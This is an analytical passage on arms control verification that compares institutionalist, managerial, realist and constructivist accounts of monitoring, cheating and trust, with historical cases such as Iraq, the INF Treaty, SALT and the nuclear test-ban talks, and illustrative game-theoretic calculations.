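Institutions can sometimes make up for this by raising the penalty for getting caught. Keohane and Martin stress issue linkage, in which a dispute on one subject affects bargains on another. During the Falklands War, for instance, European Community members tied their sanctions against Argentina to a quarrel over budget contributions, which helped Britain keep the sanctions in place. The United States similarly tied progress on later arms treaties to the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Soviet government eventually admitted that the radar was a breach and agreed to dismantle it. In the model, linkage widens the gap between c and d, so a given detection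 rate deters more.

### Who does the monitoring?

The model treats p as given, but someone has to carry out the monitoring and pay for it. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, criticizes institutionalists for basing their theory on information while hardly asking how institutions obtain it. Dai's answer depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily notice the harm and tell who caused it, and on whether their governments want to protect them.

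| Regime | Can victims easily detect a violation? | Do their governments want it exposed? | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Yes | A treaty organisation |
| World trade rules | Yes | Usually | Firms notice, and governments file complaints |
| Human rights treaties | Yes | No | Victims and campaign groups |
| Many environmental treaties | No | Often not | Campaign groups |

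States cannot rely on complaints to reveal arms control violations. An exporter knows at once when a foreign market closes, but a secret weapons programme does no harm that others would notice until its owner tests or uses a weapon, and the people who work on it are sworn to silence. South Africa kept its nuclear programme out of public view for about twenty years. States therefore have to watch each other or pay an organisation to do it, and a shared inspectorate becomes the cheaper option as more states join. Under the non-proliferation treaty, states let the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely inspect declared facilities and request special inspections when it has suspicions.

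Dai explains which arrangement gives states the best value for money, and says it may not be the one that catches the most violations. The agency's inspectors, for example, missed Iraq's programme. Governments may accept too low a detection rate because they will not pay for more monitoring, or because stronger monitoring would expose military secrets.

It also matters whether governments believe the monitor. When each party to a bilateral treaty does its own checking, it trusts its own analysts. Antonia Chayes notes that giving the job to an international body creates a new worry about whether that body is objective and competent. Such bodies also have less money than governments, so they buy time on other people's satellites, and a cheat who knows when a satellite will pass can stop work until it has gone. Even so, United Nations inspectors in Iraq came closer to the truth before the 2003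 invasion than American intelligence did. The United States invaded anyway, which is a problem for the institutionalist view that good information reassures governments.

### How a regime can end when nobody cheats

Poor monitoring misses real violations and can produce evidence of violations that never happened. American officials wrongly told the Security Council that trucks in satellite images of Iraq were mobile weapons laboratories. Chemical and biological programmes are especially easy to misread because the same equipment can make medicines or weapons.

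Such mistakes can end cooperation in the repeated game even if both sides keep every rule. In this example, the original numbers still apply, with a gain from cheating of 4, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that A's analysts wrongly conclude that B has cheated. If A responds by ending cooperation for good, the treaty will probably end within fourteen years, even with full compliance. The risk also weakens B's reason to comply, since B may lose the benefits of the treaty whatever it does, so the detection rate needed to deter B rises from about 22 percent to about 37 percent.

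Real governments rarely abandon an agreement at the first alarm. A could suspend cooperation for a few years and then resume it, so that a mistake would not end cooperation permanently. But a milder penalty deters less, so A can rely on one only if its monitoring is good enough. Leaving false alarms aside, a three-year suspension is enough to deter a gain of 4 if A detects 90 percent of violations, but the suspension has to last thirteen years if A detects only 30 percent. A state with poor monitoring needs harsh penalties to deter cheating, and is also the most likely to impose them on an innocent partner.

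Suppose, then, that A decides to wait. B's undeclared hall contains tractors, but B's explanation does not satisfy A, and the commission that should settle the matter has made no progress. A stays in the treaty but quietly pays for a missile production line that it could start up at short notice, which the treaty allows. B's satellites photograph the new factory, B wonders what it is for, and B builds one too.

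Both states are now hedging, which makes the treaty less attractive. If the factories cost each side half a unit a year, c falls from 3 to 2.5 and the required detection rate rises from 22 to about 30 percent. A ready production line also shortens breakout time, so cheating would bring a larger gain. If g rises from 4 to 6, the required rate becomes 44 percent. The inspectors are as likely to detect cheating as before, but that is no longer enough. Each government can see that the other now has more reason to cheat, and eventually one announces that it will not be bound by a treaty it cannot trust, even though neither has broken it.

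It is hard to say how often this happens. Chayes and Chayes give a reason to think it is rarer than the model implies. From the Reagan administration onwards, presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations, but nobody in government seriously tried to leave the treaties. Chayes and Chayes explain that the alleged violations did not threaten American security or the basic bargain, so leaders tolerated them. Suspicion seems to endanger a regime mainly when the suspected violation would matter militarily, as a realist would predict. Antonia Chayes goes further and thinks that during the Cold War the weapons themselves did far more to deter than verification did.

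A government's complaints about monitoring are also unreliable evidence. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* reports that President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept inspection. SIPRI generally holds that attitudes to verification follow the wider political relationship more than they shape it.

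One can test a government's complaints about weak monitoring by seeing whether it accepts stronger monitoring when offered. In 1987, when the Soviet Union agreed to almost unlimited inspection on its territory, the United States retreated from its earlier demands. The INF Treaty still included extensive inspections, so the American concern was real, but evidently smaller than the demands had suggested. To blame weak monitoring for the end of a regime, one would want to show that the government that left had asked for stronger monitoring, would have accepted it for both sides, and could not get it.

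### Do states break treaties on purpose?

The repeated-game model assumes that a violator has weighed the consequences and decided to cheat. Chayes and Chayes think this is unusual. Governments do not constantly recalculate their interests, because analysis takes resources and officials are busy. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade everyone else. States also spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests, so they are seldom bound by terms they never wanted.

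On this "managerial" view, most apparent violations have more ordinary causes than deliberate cheating. Treaty language may be ambiguous. Some treaties are much more detailed than others (the 1963 test ban treaty runs to two or three pages, while START is as thick as a telephone book), but more detail does not always help, because precise rules create loopholes. A state may also lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Large changes also take time, so a state that is willing to comply can appear to be cheating if it is assessed too early.

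The remedy is then to manage the problem by clarifying the rules, helping states that cannot comply and making everyone's behaviour easier to see. Chayes and Chayes compare a treaty to a speed limit. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over it, and the system works as long as most people stay near the limit. Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they think the other violations Washington alleged against the Soviet Union are open to argument.

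Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that treaties require very little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsal time has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Similarly, states choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break.

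Downs and colleagues want to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and no punishment, however long, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

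Many Cold War treaties look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence about whether states would comply with a treaty that required significant sacrifices.

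The INF Treaty and START are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because they required real cuts and contained no formal penalties. START reduced the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but a critic could fairly object that one could use the same argument to explain away any deep treaty that states keep without punishment. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic upheavals and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but they concentrate on enforcement because governments know how to use it.

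### What evidence would decide between them?

Compliance rates cannot settle the argument, since both camps expect them to be high. Chayes and Chayes also deny that anyone could measure them properly, because it is unclear how to score a state like Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption. They also cite Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of compliance. They take this as a sign that wilful violation is rare, but it could equally be because states sign only convenient treaties and so seldom face the question.

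A better test would hold depth constant by estimating what each party was going to do anyway, perhaps from its plans or from the trend before the treaty, and then looking only at agreements that demanded a large change. The managerial view would gain a lot of support if states usually kept those agreements without any threat of punishment, but enforcement would look necessary if they kept them only where penalties were strong. Trade offers some evidence that enforcement is necessary. When governments agreed to much deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic, whereas the old system had authorised it only once. This shows that the negotiators thought they needed stronger enforcement, but it doesn't show that the enforcement worked.

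Violations may tell us more than treaties do about why states break the rules. If the managerial view is right, violations should be concentrated in vague clauses and poor countries, and should become rarer after clarification or aid. If states cheat for gain, capable governments should break clear rules where the rewards are high, and should stop when the penalty rises. The record of the Washington Naval Treaty, which was unusually ambitious, fits the second explanation better. Several rich navies exceeded its plain limits on tonnage. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. However, the treaty's ban on new fortifications in the Pacific was vague, so ambiguity also played a part.

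For over two decades, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships exceeded the limit many times over. From 1978 the rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Keohane and Martin cite Ronald Mitchell's research as evidence that rules change behaviour. Downs and colleagues cite the same research as evidence for enforcement, because ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But violations also became easier to detect, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Detection and punishment improved together, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require a regime in which only one of them changed.

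In arms control, concealment is probably the most useful clue to whether a state is unable or unwilling to comply. After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its successor states seemed likely to lack the money and expertise to destroy their weapons as START required. A government in that position has little reason to hide its missiles or turn down help. Iraq, by contrast, went to great lengths to hide its nuclear programme from inspectors, and technical assistance with compliance would not have stopped the programme.

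## Why do states accept monitoring that is too weak?

Concealment can also lead other states to overestimate what is hidden. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. Its officials still obstructed United Nations inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. Iraq could apparently have avoided the war by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

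*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats Iraq as one case of a general puzzle. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could usually reach the same political settlement without it and share the savings, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the transparency–security trade-off rather than to fear of secret cheating. A state can always ease that fear by opening its territory until the other side is satisfied, but the access also exposes military secrets, so the two sides settle for less of it or reach no agreement at all.

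### A minimum and a maximum

In the model, player A monitors and player B might arm, as in the missile-site example. They bargain over something they both want. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B is visibly stronger and A has to offer B more from then on.

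Without a deal, B arms and keeps inspectors out, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or a build-up. B keeps inspectors out because they might learn things that would help A in a war. It is not trying to hide its arming, since A already assumes it.

Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes it better offers in return. In a closed deal, A monitors B using only its own satellites, spies and intercepted communications. In an open deal, B also helps with the monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors or reporting data. If A catches B investing in arms, the deal ends and both return to the worse situation they were in without it.

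A closed deal works if what B expects to lose through exposure is at least as large as what it expects to gain by arming:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

S is the surplus, the costs of arming or fighting that the deal saves, and is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with its new arms than under punishment. τ is the probability that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the discount factor, as before. B loses its reward if the investment succeeds, because A then sees the result, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The term in square brackets is the combined probability of those two outcomes. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, after subtracting the cost of investing.

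Coe and Vaynman give no numerical example, so this one uses illustrative values: δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and S = 3. S and G are assumed here, whereas in the full model they follow from what each side would get in peace and in war. If G is 8, the temptation is 0.56, and A needs a detection probability of about 0.11. If G is 16, the temptation is 1.32, and A needs about 0.40. Monitoring that misses almost nine attempts in ten can therefore be good enough if new arms would bring B only a modest gain, but it is far too weak if the gain would be large.

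If A's own intelligence falls short of this minimum, B has to reveal more. But A could use what it learns to attack B or out-arm it, and cannot make a binding promise not to, so there is also a maximum that B can safely reveal. No settlement can keep both sides in the deal if what A could get by turning on an exposed B, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, is more than everything the two have to divide.

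The same example shows how the limits interact. With δ at 0.95, everything at stake is worth 20 in total. Suppose A expects 15 from a conflict and B expects 2, which leaves the surplus of 3. Suppose also that B would expect 18 once newly armed, so G is 16. The deal then survives as long as openness raises what A expects from a conflict to no more than about 16.6.

Suppose A can detect 10 percent of investments without B's help. If each further ten percentage points of detection improves A's prospects by 0.2, at B's expense, the minimum is about 0.43 and the maximum about 0.90, so many inspection schemes would work. If each ten points improves A's prospects by 1, the maximum falls to about 0.26, which is below the minimum, so no scheme works even though both sides would gain from a deal.

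### Why the trade-off matters so much in this model

Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however large B's gain from arming. Openness would not harm B, so B could keep granting more access until A was satisfied, and detection would never need to be perfect.

This differs from the repeated game in the last section, where a large enough gain made cheating worthwhile even when detection was certain, because the two models treat time differently. In the repeated game, a cheat collects its whole gain before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman assume periods are short, so k and λ are small and a single period of investment is unlikely to produce much. If λ were 0.5 in the example with a gain of 16, the temptation would be 7.4, while the left-hand side could never exceed 2.85, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating. As periods get shorter, the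 temptation shrinks towards zero, but the reward that B would lose does not.

The assumption suits battleships, which take years to build, better than anything a state can convert to military use overnight. Coe and Vaynman reply that if A would respond slowly to B's arming under a deal, it would respond just as slowly without one, so perfect monitoring leaves A no worse off militarily and saves both sides money. That is a good reason for A to sign, but they assume that A's government will respond at all once it knows B is arming, which Iklé doubted. Their model also leaves out false alarms. They say that a few would not change their results much, but more would make any deal harder to sustain.

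The theory combines an institutionalist concern with information, which sets the minimum level of monitoring, and a realist concern with relative gains, which sets the maximum. Institutionalists who see talks fail for lack of monitoring usually recommend more of it, but under this theory that advice may be useless because negotiators may already have rejected more monitoring as unsafe. Realists usually look for a shift in power that happens outside the agreement, whereas in this theory the inspections themselves would shift power.

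### The evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, asking what officials at the time thought about detection, the gains from cheating and the risks of inspection.

In Iraq, all three made failure more likely. Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would have made Iraq much stronger, and it still had the experts to build them. Important parts of its earlier programmes had stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 American analysts largely presumed that the programmes continued. Because Iraq had hidden weapons work successfully before, a lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and only very intrusive inspections could have.

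But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. CIA officers had joined earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes, which also guarded Saddam. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

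Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes that Washington mainly wanted disarmament. If Washington wanted Saddam gone anyway, a clean inspection report might not have prevented the war.

The talks between the world wars are a cleaner comparison, because the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered.

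Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men that no treaty could easily count, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French admitted that the system worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement, but Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. American officials similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

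The British worry does not quite fit the model, in which B fears that A will attack or out-arm it. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown that the promise was worth little. British ministers were at least as afraid of France learning this as they were of being attacked or out-armed. Exposure was still dangerous, but part of the danger was losing a partner's confidence.

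Cold War governments discussed this trade-off openly among themselves. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more dangerous. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. According to SIPRI, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate target locations, which Open Skies flights would have supplied. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, but four years later it accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that Moscow did not object to inspectors on principle.

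They then compare pairs of negotiations in which one attempt failed and a later one succeeded. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, satellites were not enough for monitoring because mobile launchers could move the missiles at night. During the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter plants working on radar and stealth aircraft. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections.

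The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a much narrower arrangement in which each side would permanently monitor the gates of one factory on the other's territory. The Soviet plant made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister. It could tell the two missiles apart while revealing little else about the SS-25. In the model's terms, the scanner raised the probability of detection without much improving A's prospects in a war.

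Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk. They came to suspect that the armed forces were using secrecy to hide disorganisation more than to hide anything an enemy could exploit. In a Politburo debate in August 1986 about inspecting conventional forces, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", and the civilians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman rightly count this as a new assessment of the trade-off. But Gorbachev had become leader in 1985, and letting inspectors in gave him more control over his generals, so domestic politics explains at least part of the change.

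The other pair begins with a 1964 proposal to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The United States asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American production plants either. SALT I, the set of agreements signed in 1972, limited similar forces without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. SALT I limited silos and submarines, and this close match is probably their best evidence.

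However, the balance of power had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a large numerical disadvantage, a point the article's appendix mentions only in a footnote. By the early 1970s the two sides were roughly equal, so a realist can explain both cases by that shift.

Together, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The cases show that officials often took the trade-off seriously, but it is harder to show how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented if the trade-off had not existed.

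Coe and Vaynman also suggest ways to ease the problem. Better remote sensing lets A detect more without B's help, and open societies are easier to watch from outside. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether B is complying, but B has to trust that spies will not infiltrate it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that. Partial access may be another answer. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so a deal without the gap might not have been possible.

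### Some technologies are harder to inspect than others

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what inspectors have to look at. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties determine how much trouble this causes.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, comes from a different production process or sits in different places, and when converting the civilian version to military use would take a long time. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper. Low distinguishability raises the minimum monitoring that A needs, while high integration lowers the maximum that B can safely allow. This is because inspectors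 checking one weapon will see many other things that depend on the same technology.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category as they developed, making 29 cases in total.

| | Few, specialised uses | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites and other space systems before 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which relied on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
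| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space systems since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Nuclear technology shows why a low score on one property need not prevent an agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces, and a visit reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, when West German officials talked to Washington about inspections under the non-proliferation treaty, they worried that the Soviets would use the inspections to steal industrial secrets but raised no wider military danger. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that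 they were not building a bomb.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit because they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles. By 1971 space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in hardened silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites had little to do with this change. The change is another possible reason why SALT I succeeded where the freeze had failed.

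A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s armies, shipping firms and surveyors all relied on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much.

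That report should be read with caution. The following year, SIPRI cited an analysis which found that many administration officials opposed any anti-satellite agreement and would use verification as their public argument against one. Other analysts had made a strong case that such a ban would be highly verifiable. If they were right, this case is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of whether a ban could be verified.

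The category where agreements almost never happen is also small, with only five cases. One of them, modern biotechnology, does have a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count this case as support for their theory because the treaty has no serious verification. That is fair if the question is what states can verify, but the treaty also shows that states sometimes sign agreements they know they cannot check.

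Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail for the same reasons. Only access to a system's inner workings would show what it is for, and governments will refuse that access because so many weapons and products will depend on AI. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI rather than how they develop it, although a state could then respond only after the harm was done. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so the comparison does not show whether states could limit the hardware that AI runs on.

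### Who decides what is adequate?

An analyst cannot find the minimum detection rate by calculation alone. The American standard of "adequate" verification from the 1970s does not specify how much confidence counts as high, which violations are significant or how early a warning has to come. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that judgments about whether a treaty is verifiable depend on assumptions about the parties' motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses. Those assumptions largely determine the size of the temptation and the penalty in the inequality, and therefore the detection rate that counts as enough.

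Opinions about whether monitoring is adequate can therefore change while the monitoring stays the same. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency conceded that the Biological Weapons Convention was difficult to verify, but thought it served American interests because biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not affect the nuclear balance. By 1984 Vice-President George Bush was complaining that the same treaty had no effective verification. The Reagan administration had by then replaced "adequate" with "effective" as its official standard, which, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, emphasized on-site inspection.

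*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) puts this kind of politics at the centre of its explanation. Gallagher argues that states reach agreement when the key players at home and abroad want an accord and believe that workable verification has acceptable drawbacks. She attributes failure partly to the temptations to cheat and spy that come with monitoring a rival, which is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument, and partly to opponents of arms control who deliberately make the verification problem harder.

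Her subject was the long effort to ban nuclear tests, which nearly succeeded in 1963 but broke down over a difference of a few inspections a year. In 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Some signals would still look like earthquakes, and the United States wanted to inspect the sites they came from. It first demanded the right to inspect any unidentified event, then asked for 20 inspections a year. By 1963 it was asking for seven and was privately willing to accept six. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that Kennedy would even have considered five. The Soviet Union offered two or three and would not go higher.

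American negotiators insisted that the number of inspections was a technical question, while the Soviets called it a political one. Rough arithmetic supports the Soviet view. The earlier American figure of 20 inspections was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. Suppose five of those 100 were secret Soviet tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven inspections would then have a 31 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have a 14 percent chance. (Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events and do better.) In the earlier example, 14 percent is enough to deter a cheat who stands to gain 8, but 31 percent is too little to deter one who stands to gain 16. Whether three or seven inspections were enough therefore depended on how much secret testing was worth to Moscow, which seismology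 cannot measure. SIPRI reports that a growing number of American experts thought three would be enough.

Kennedy also had to consider who would accept the number of inspections. Ratification required two-thirds of the Senate, and the treaty would have failed if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had testified against it. The Chiefs doubted that the United States could detect secret underground tests, but they also wanted to keep testing because they considered it essential to American superiority. More inspections would have addressed only their doubts about detection. Defence secretary Robert McNamara thought that a ban carried some risk, but less than unrestricted testing.

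The trade-off mattered to the Soviets. Khrushchev complained that Western scientists who favoured inspections wanted to bring spies into the country, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A 1963 American government paper likewise concluded that Moscow mainly feared revealing targets. The talks failed over more than the difference between three and seven inspections, since the two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. The Joint Chiefs approved it on conditions about future American testing and better national monitoring.

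Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is severe. Hawks and doves want different amounts of monitoring because they disagree about how much the other side would gain by cheating and how likely it is to get caught. If inspection carried no security risk, the two governments could adopt whatever level satisfied the most suspicious group in either country, and the domestic argument would end. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that people who want military superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

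This is a good answer to opponents who sincerely doubt that the other side will comply, but not to those who want the weapons or the tests, because they have no reason to stop asking for more monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's appendix reports that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. In *Science & Global Security*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe a later case in which the two governments renegotiated, from 1982 to 1990, the verification of two test-limitation treaties that both had observed since 1977. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

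The trade-off cannot explain the last case in Gallagher's history. The Reagan administration announced that a comprehensive test ban was not an American priority even if satisfactory verification was possible, so a safer kind of inspection would not have changed its position.

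## What is verification for in the constructivist view, and why do some norms fail to take hold?

Better inspections cannot satisfy a government that does not want a ban. Realists and institutionalists mostly take what governments want as given, while constructivists ask where those wants come from and whether verifying an agreement can change them.

Constructivists' standard example comes from Alexander Wendt, one of the best-known among them. A large British nuclear arsenal worries the United States far less than a handful of North Korean weapons, although the British weapons are no less destructive. Ford (2020) retells this example in *To Tango Alone* to show that a threat depends on the relationship between states as well as on their weapons. If so, verification might make two states safer even when it removes no weapons, by changing how each sees the other.

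### What checking can change

Two governments must agree on what a missile is before they can count them. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They distinguish norms that restrain behaviour from norms that create new categories of actor, interest or action. Treaty counting rules do both, since they create a category such as the "deployed strategic launcher" and limit how many a state may have. After years of exchanging lists that use these categories, officials on both sides may come to describe the problem in the same terms.

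Verification also creates routine work, such as writing and reading notifications. Chayes and Chayes value routine because it saves officials effort, whereas constructivists think it can also change what officials want. Finnemore and Sikkink describe two ways this might happen. Professional training teaches people to value some things above others, as doctors learn to put life first. Repetition can have a similar effect. Early theorists of European integration expected officials who worked together on technical tasks to start trusting and eventually identifying with one another.

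Accepting inspection can also show what kind of state a government wants to be. Governments may follow a norm to look legitimate at home and abroad, to belong to a group, or to think well of themselves. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, published by China Daily, China claims to have "the most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear-armed state. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Beijing described itself more modestly in 1995, mainly as a "reliable force". Such claims are easy to make. China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and because China is secretive, outsiders can only guess at the purpose. Letting inspectors in would be harder than making claims, and so would be a more believable signal.

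The last purpose is to build trust between former enemies. Whether verification does this is harder to assess, because trust may be a cause of inspections as well as a result.

### Scientists with a shared problem

Emanuel Adler, another constructivist, traced the idea of nuclear arms control to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what would solve it. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a war, so leaders relied on the experts' models instead of experience. In the late 1950s American strategists argued that the superpowers had a common interest in stability, and later that missile defences could endanger it. A state with a good shield might hope to strike first and block the weakened retaliation, and its rival would know this. Some of these strategists joined the Kennedy administration, and others argued the case to Soviet scientists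 at unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences.

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument and defended missile defences as a way to save lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. This sequence is consistent with Adler's explanation, but Soviet leaders also had a simpler reason to sign if, like Laird and Packard, they expected American missile defences to be better. The scientists' meetings probably helped Soviet leaders see a strict limit as a respectable proposal, but it is much less clear that the treaty depended on them.

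The Group of Scientific Experts is a longer test of what joint technical work can do. The disarmament conference in Geneva created it in 1976, at Sweden's proposal, to study how countries could cooperate in detecting underground nuclear tests. It had no authority to negotiate a ban. Seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries designed a worldwide network and ran large trial exchanges of data in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they took much of its seismic monitoring system from this work and had far less to argue about than negotiators in 1963. However, both superpowers tested for most of the 1980s while the group was meeting. There is little sign that agreement on the seismology persuaded governments to seek a treaty, though it made one easier to write once they had decided to.

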